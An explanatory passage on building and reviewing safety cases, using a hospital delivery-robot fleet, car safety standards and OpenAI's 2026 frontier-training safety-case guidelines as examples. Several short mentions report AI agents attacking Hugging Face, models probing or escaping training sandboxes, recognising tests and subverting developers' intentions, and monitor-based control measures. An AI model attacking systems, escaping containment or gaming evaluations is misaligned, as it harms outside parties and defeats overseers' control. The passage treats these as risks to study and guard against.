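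The figure of 67 days comes from the rule of three, which for 600 clean shifts gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the failure rate per shift. A hospital manager who reads "fixed" will expect a much lower rate. The manager must then decide whether to accept the risk, pay for more testing, or add a porter to check the doors.

The last row makes the entry useful later. Waymo's cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes on 9 November, after eight incidents in the previous six weeks. If a single recurrence had been enough to reopen the entry and restore the interim limit, the cars would have been taken off freeways in early October.

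The limit is twelve robots because, if the hospital bought four more, both wings could reach their cap of eight. A robot in either wing could then cross only after one from the other wing had crossed, so none could cross.

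## Test evidence in a safety case

The hospital's log entry records a hazard, its controls and a clean retest. A manager who has to approve the fleet also needs to know why those results are good enough, and a safety case explains why. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, so a sceptical reader should be able to find and attack the weakest step.

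### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "robots block an exit less than once in 60 days". *Evidence* is whatever establishes the facts, such as the record of a simulation. An *argument* is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to leave out the argument because it seems obvious. But 600 simulated shifts without incident support a claim about the hospital only if the simulated nurses behave roughly like real ones, and someone has to state and justify that assumption.

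Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 papers on the subject. (Most of them work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and they are not the group that tested ACAS X.) They distinguish five kinds of reasoning, which look like this in the hospital:

- **Deductive:** the robots have no way to call a lift, so they can't leave the floor.
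- **Inductive:** the robots gave way to people in every trial, so they will probably do so on the ward.
- **Statistical:** no exit was blocked in 600 shifts, so the rate is probably below 0.5 per cent.
- **Abductive:** the stop rule best explains the jams, and they disappeared when the engineers changed how robots enter doorways.
- **Analogical:** a similar hospital has used the same robots safely for two years.

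According to Lee and colleagues, traditional engineering relies mostly on deduction, in the form "if all components are safe, the system is safe". This inference is invalid for systems that can have emergent failures.

One of their own examples has a similar weakness. In it, an AI system for evaluating documents is judged acceptable because each of its four layers of protection (policy, testing, access controls and monitoring) meets its criteria and someone has verified the interfaces between them. Checking the interfaces helps, but the hospital's cap and access rule might have passed the same check and still combined to block an exit.

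### The completeness claim

Many traditional safety cases have this structure:

1. The engineers have identified all the significant hazards.
2. A control reduces the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level.
3. Therefore the system is acceptably safe.

According to Koopman and Widen, car engineers working under ISO 26262 mitigate each hazard separately and then consider the car safe. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to examine how the risks from different hazards affect one another, or to add those risks up. Concluding that the car is safe therefore means assuming that the list of hazards is complete and that the controls don't interfere with one another.

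Nobody can confirm the first assumption by reading the list, but the wording of its entries matters a lot. In one case that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. The company tried to present this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Although the exact sequence was hard to foresee, "the car moves off after a collision while someone may be underneath" is an obvious hazard, and it covers every way a person could end up there.

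A team can make a reasonable case that it has listed all the hazardous states, since a hospital robot may have only a dozen or so. It has a much weaker case for having listed every way of reaching them, and emergent failures mostly come from the ways it missed.

In an analysis-first programme, the main support for completeness is the method. An analyst who has asked four questions about every command has at least covered the commands in the drawing. A second analyst working separately gives stronger support, because the overlap between the two lists indicates how many hazards both have missed. In the comparison of STPA and FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system, the FMEA analyst contributed 19 hazards to the merged list, and the STPA analyst had also found 11 of them, or 58 per cent. If the STPA analyst's 22 hazards were also 58 per cent of the total, there would be about 38 hazards,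 eight more than the two analysts found between them. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that one analyst finds hard to spot is usually hard for the other too.

A test-first team can argue that new kinds of failure have become rare, for example with a Good–Turing estimate. This argument applies only to the conditions the team tested.

Each approach can also check the other. Suppose exploratory testers who haven't seen the hazard log find 20 different failures, and every one matches an entry. This is evidence that the log is thorough, because the testers could have found failures that weren't in it. But the result is also consistent with the log missing about one in seven of the failures that such testers would find.

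### Discovery-driven evaluation

Lee and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every hazard of an AI system, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only in tests that resemble real use. Their *discovery-driven evaluation pattern* is a reusable outline for arguing that a system is safe without such a list. It uses claims that hold only in a stated context, claims that the system lacks a particular dangerous ability, and claims that it is no worse than a reference system.

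In their example, the top claim is that an AI system is safe for certain tasks in context C under control K. The agent that shuts down idle machines in a data centre could have a case like this:

1. **The controls hold (deductive).** The context is 400 machines that serve no customers. Software outside the agent lets it send only the shutdown command, at most ten times an hour.
2. **The team understands the hazards it has found (abductive).** In tests, the agent cut off calculations because its list of idle machines was out of date. Each machine now rejects a shutdown while a transfer is open, and the failure has disappeared.
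3. **The remaining risk is low enough (statistical).** After the fix, the rate of harmful shutdowns is below a stated threshold, with a stated level of confidence.
4. **The search continues.** The team documents how it keeps looking for hazards and which monitoring results would make it revise the case.

In a traditional safety case, every newly discovered hazard is evidence that the first claim was false. Here the team expects new hazards and has a place in the case to record them, so engineers have less reason to play down a surprising result.

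The pattern still requires completeness, but much of it moves into the operating limits. If the top claim holds only in context C, the team has to describe every feature of the context that matters, and someone has to enforce the limits. Koopman and Widen point out that other industries often leave this to a human operator, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in extreme weather. A driverless car by default has to refuse trips outside its limits itself, and respond safely if conditions suddenly change on the way. They also mention robotaxis that became stranded in large numbers because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network. Limits on roads and weather would not have prevented this.

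The same issue arises with controls, such as Lee and colleagues' example that an AI system without external network access can't leak sensitive data. The argument holds only if the system has no other way out, and the 2026 evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic failed because a route had been left open.

The evidence for the pattern must also show "completeness of evaluation coverage", which is close to the claim that Lee and colleagues set out to avoid. The rate measured in the third step has a related limitation, because it includes only harms that the test oracle can detect.

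So the pattern mostly moves the completeness claim from the agent's behaviour to the controls, though this can still be an improvement. A sealed network has far fewer exits than an agent has ways to misbehave, and engineers can inspect and attack those exits. A steel barrier keeps a robot in the wing whatever made it try to leave. Other controls help only against particular causes. For example, the limit of eight robots per wing makes jams less likely, but it doesn't stop a robot from taking medicine to the wrong bed.

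### A small safety case for the robots

Suppose the hospital's managers decided before the retest that they would accept at most one blocked exit in 60 days, provided a porter can clear it quickly. The top claim is that a fleet of twelve robots, with no more than eight in either wing, poses an acceptable risk of blocking an exit during a fire. Four narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence |
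|---|---|
| A. Robots block an exit less than once in 60 days | No blocked exit in 600 simulated shifts with both controls on, which gives an upper bound of one in 67 days |
| B. Neither wing ever holds more than eight robots | Tests in which engineers restart the server or push a robot into the next wing by hand |
| C. A porter clears any blocked exit within 20 minutes | Timed drills on day and night shifts |
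| D. The simulator includes the important causes of blocked exits | The STPA, the hazard log and the exploratory tests |

Claim D is the completeness claim again, limited to one hazard.

A reviewer then adds *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The first, against claim A, is that the retest used normal radio delays, although late messages can let a second robot into an occupied doorway. Argument alone can't answer this, so the engineers fit each fire doorway with a sensor, change the server so that it admits a robot only when the sensor shows an empty doorway, and repeat the retest with delays of up to 15 seconds. The robots complete another 600 clean shifts, which resolves the defeater.

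The second defeater, against claim D, is that the simulator leaves out the other company's cleaning robots, which use the same doors at night. The engineers saw no problems when they watched both fleets for 200 night shifts, but that was before they introduced the access rule. They have no up-to-date evidence, so they narrow the claim. The delivery robots now stop before the cleaning robots start, and the hospital goes without night deliveries until somebody has tested the two fleets together.

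The first defeater led to a new sensor and the second to a tighter operating limit. If the team had replied only that late messages are rare and that the cleaning robots have never caused trouble, both defeaters should have stayed open. A manager can still approve a case with an open defeater, but does so knowing about the gap.

### What makes test evidence weak

The night-shift result is weak because it is out of date. Koopman and Wagner give a similar warning about road-test campaigns in which the developer changes the car's software partway through. AI agents are especially prone to this problem because many companies build them on another company's model, which the supplier may update without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out. The evidence in a safety case should therefore include the exact version tested, and a defeater should open automatically when the version changes.

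Test cases can also be unrepresentative. Koopman and Wagner mention developers who build up "easy" miles or avoid riskier conditions within a car's operating limits.

Lee and colleagues' case study shows how such weaknesses can combine with a poor oracle. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured the inconsistency between the two reviewers in each pair. Across 200 synthetic bids, it averaged 3.0 per cent for two humans and 2.8 per cent for a human with the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse.

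A good reviewer of the safety case would raise several defeaters. Two people scoring a bid can agree on the same wrong score, so consistency is weak evidence that a decision is right. It is no evidence about privacy or security, which are also in the researchers' definition of risk. Real bids may be harder than synthetic ones. If the percentages count bids, the gap between the pairs is less than half a bid. The acceptance limit is also unclear. Lee and colleagues set it at 5 per cent for the difference between the pairs but compare it with the AI pair's own figure of 2.8 per cent. If the limit applies to the difference, the AI pair could reach almost 8 per cent, more than twice the human figure, and still pass. In their review, Lee and colleagues criticise other safety cases for vague acceptance criteria of this kind.

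Selective reporting is harder to detect because the evidence that would reveal it is missing. Suppose robots block an exit in 1 per cent of shifts. A test of 200 shifts will find no blocked exits about 13 per cent of the time. If the team runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting no blocked exits rises to 51 per cent. A reviewer can ask for a plan written before the first run and a list of every run since, including any stopped early.

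Testers who depend on the developer may do any of these things without meaning to. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

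- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims are easy to challenge, but OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can explain publicly how these limits affect its conclusions, so it is more independent than OpenAI's own staff, but it lacks the employee-level access that, according to thezvi, Sam Altman had promised in September.

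Recording a vague doubt about evidence as a defeater makes it something a team has to address. The entry should state which claim the doubt affects, what result would settle it, and its current status. Someone other than the person who produced the evidence should decide when to close the entry.

### Keeping the case current

A safety case describes a system on the day its authors finish writing. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, deals with this through *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements in operation that show whether a claim still holds. Koopman and Wagner explain that each indicator relates directly to the safety case. Some are lagging indicators, which count losses, and others are leading indicators, which give a warning before a loss. The hospital might use these:

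| Claim | Indicator | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| A. Blocked exits are rare | Times a robot stands on an exit route for more than ten seconds | There are more than ten in a month |
| B. Neither wing holds more than eight robots | Minutes with nine or more robots in a wing | There are any |
| C. A porter clears blocked exits quickly | Time from alarm to clear exit | It ever exceeds 20 minutes |
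| D. The simulator includes the important causes | Anomalies that match no entry in the hazard log | There are any |

The last indicator is the most useful for emergent failures. It measures how often something happens that the team's hazard list doesn't explain, which can reveal hazards the team hasn't thought of.

The first indicator counts near misses (short stops), which are more frequent than blocked exits and so give an earlier warning. With one blocked exit every two months, the hospital might need most of a year to notice that the rate had doubled. With ten short stops for every blocked exit, it could notice in a month or so. This works only if the short stops and the blocked exits have the same causes. A software update that freezes every robot at once would block exits with no short stops beforehand.

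Few published safety cases include anything like this. In Lee and colleagues' review, at most 10 per cent of the papers linked claims to monitoring in operation.

### Positive trust balance

Indicators can make a safety case more accurate over time, but someone still has to decide when to put the system into service. Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem for driverless cars. A developer needs large-scale use to produce enough data to show that a car is safe, but can't justify that use until it has shown this.

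The usual target is *positive risk balance*, which means that the car causes less harm than human drivers would. Koopman and Wagner accept this target, but argue that a developer can't be very sure of having met it before release, particularly if rare surprises have a heavy tail. Their alternative, *positive trust balance*, has four parts:

- The developer analyses, simulates and tests as much as is practicable, and has good reason to expect that the car will meet the target.
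- It follows established engineering practice, such as ISO 26262 for conventional software, and avoids known mistakes such as training a model on the data meant for checking it.
- It uses safety performance indicators after release, and investigates near misses without waiting for crashes.
- It has a strong safety culture, so that people report problems and managers act on them.

The developer needs less certainty at release and in return accepts much stricter monitoring afterwards. Koopman and Wagner rule out abusing this trade-off by releasing a car early and promising that updates will fix it. They also consider it unacceptable to release a car the developer suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

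This is more honest than claiming a certainty that no test can provide. Its weakest part is safety culture, because everything else depends on it and outsiders can hardly measure it. Good incident data also doesn't guarantee a fast response. Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes for weeks in autumn 2026, after a recall for the same hazard. People on the road bear the risk while the developer learns, and nobody asks for their consent. A small pilot reduces this problem. The hospital could start with four robots in one wing during the day and add more only when the indicators have stayed within their limits for a fixed period.

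### What rules and developers require

As Koopman and Widen explain, ISO 21448 accepts that finding unknown hazardous scenarios takes repeated experiments, but presumes that developers can make specifications complete enough before release. The standard therefore comes fairly close to the completeness claim.

UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, relies on the safety case more than ISO 21448 does. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. A developer could define "safe" loosely enough for its own vehicle to qualify, so the definition needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. The standard highly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle, which ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and has long lists of prompts to remind safety case writers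 of unusual conditions.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision, requires both an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis and trials on tracks and roads. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations then drafted wider rules for automated driving systems, with a safety case as a central requirement, and planned to vote on them in June 2026.

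AI developers have no equivalent of these standards, and OpenAI began to propose one after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, recommends that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grader rewards the results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

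The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not use inside the company or by customers. They include attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model in training, records that agents can't alter, and limits that block a run if the model recognises too many tests. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

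In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that the guidelines also have an item called "residual risk completeness", and worries about any approach that works by listing risks. The item repeats the completeness claim, and the worry is reasonable for the systems most likely to do something new. thezvi would also count an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a control stops it or the model gives up. Counting these attempts would provide a useful leading indicator, much like the robots' short stops.

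In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. These attacks are sensible evidence that the controls hold, since a model that can escape is more likely to find the gap than a person with a checklist. But they show only that the models have not found a way out so far, or have not revealed one.

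OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Any rule based on these scores would first need a shared test.

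### The objection from confirmation bias

A common objection is that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because the writers of a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. Leveson, whose work led to STPA, is among the critics who have made this argument.

The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

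Lee and colleagues raise the problem only for abductive reasoning, where a team can settle on a plausible explanation and stop looking, but it can affect every kind of argument. For example, an engineer who expects no failures may classify a strange run as a simulator error and leave it out of the failures reported in the safety case.

Defenders can reply that the bias comes from people and would exist without the document. An engineer who believes a system is safe will also read a hazard log or a test report favourably. A written argument at least gives critics specific steps to challenge, and using defeaters makes challenging those steps part of the job. OpenAI's guidelines include pre-mortems as a form of dissent, in which people imagine that a run has gone badly wrong and explain how. A hospital could go further and pay a second team to write the strongest case that the robots are unsafe.

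This reply works only if the critics can change the outcome. At OpenAI, the managers with a veto include the head of safety, but also research leaders who presumably want the run to go ahead. A reviewer can check by counting how many defeaters led to a change in the system or its limits. In the hospital's case, both did. If a case has 40 defeaters and its authors closed them all by rewording the argument, the reviewer should suspect that nobody seriously tried to show that the system was unsafe.
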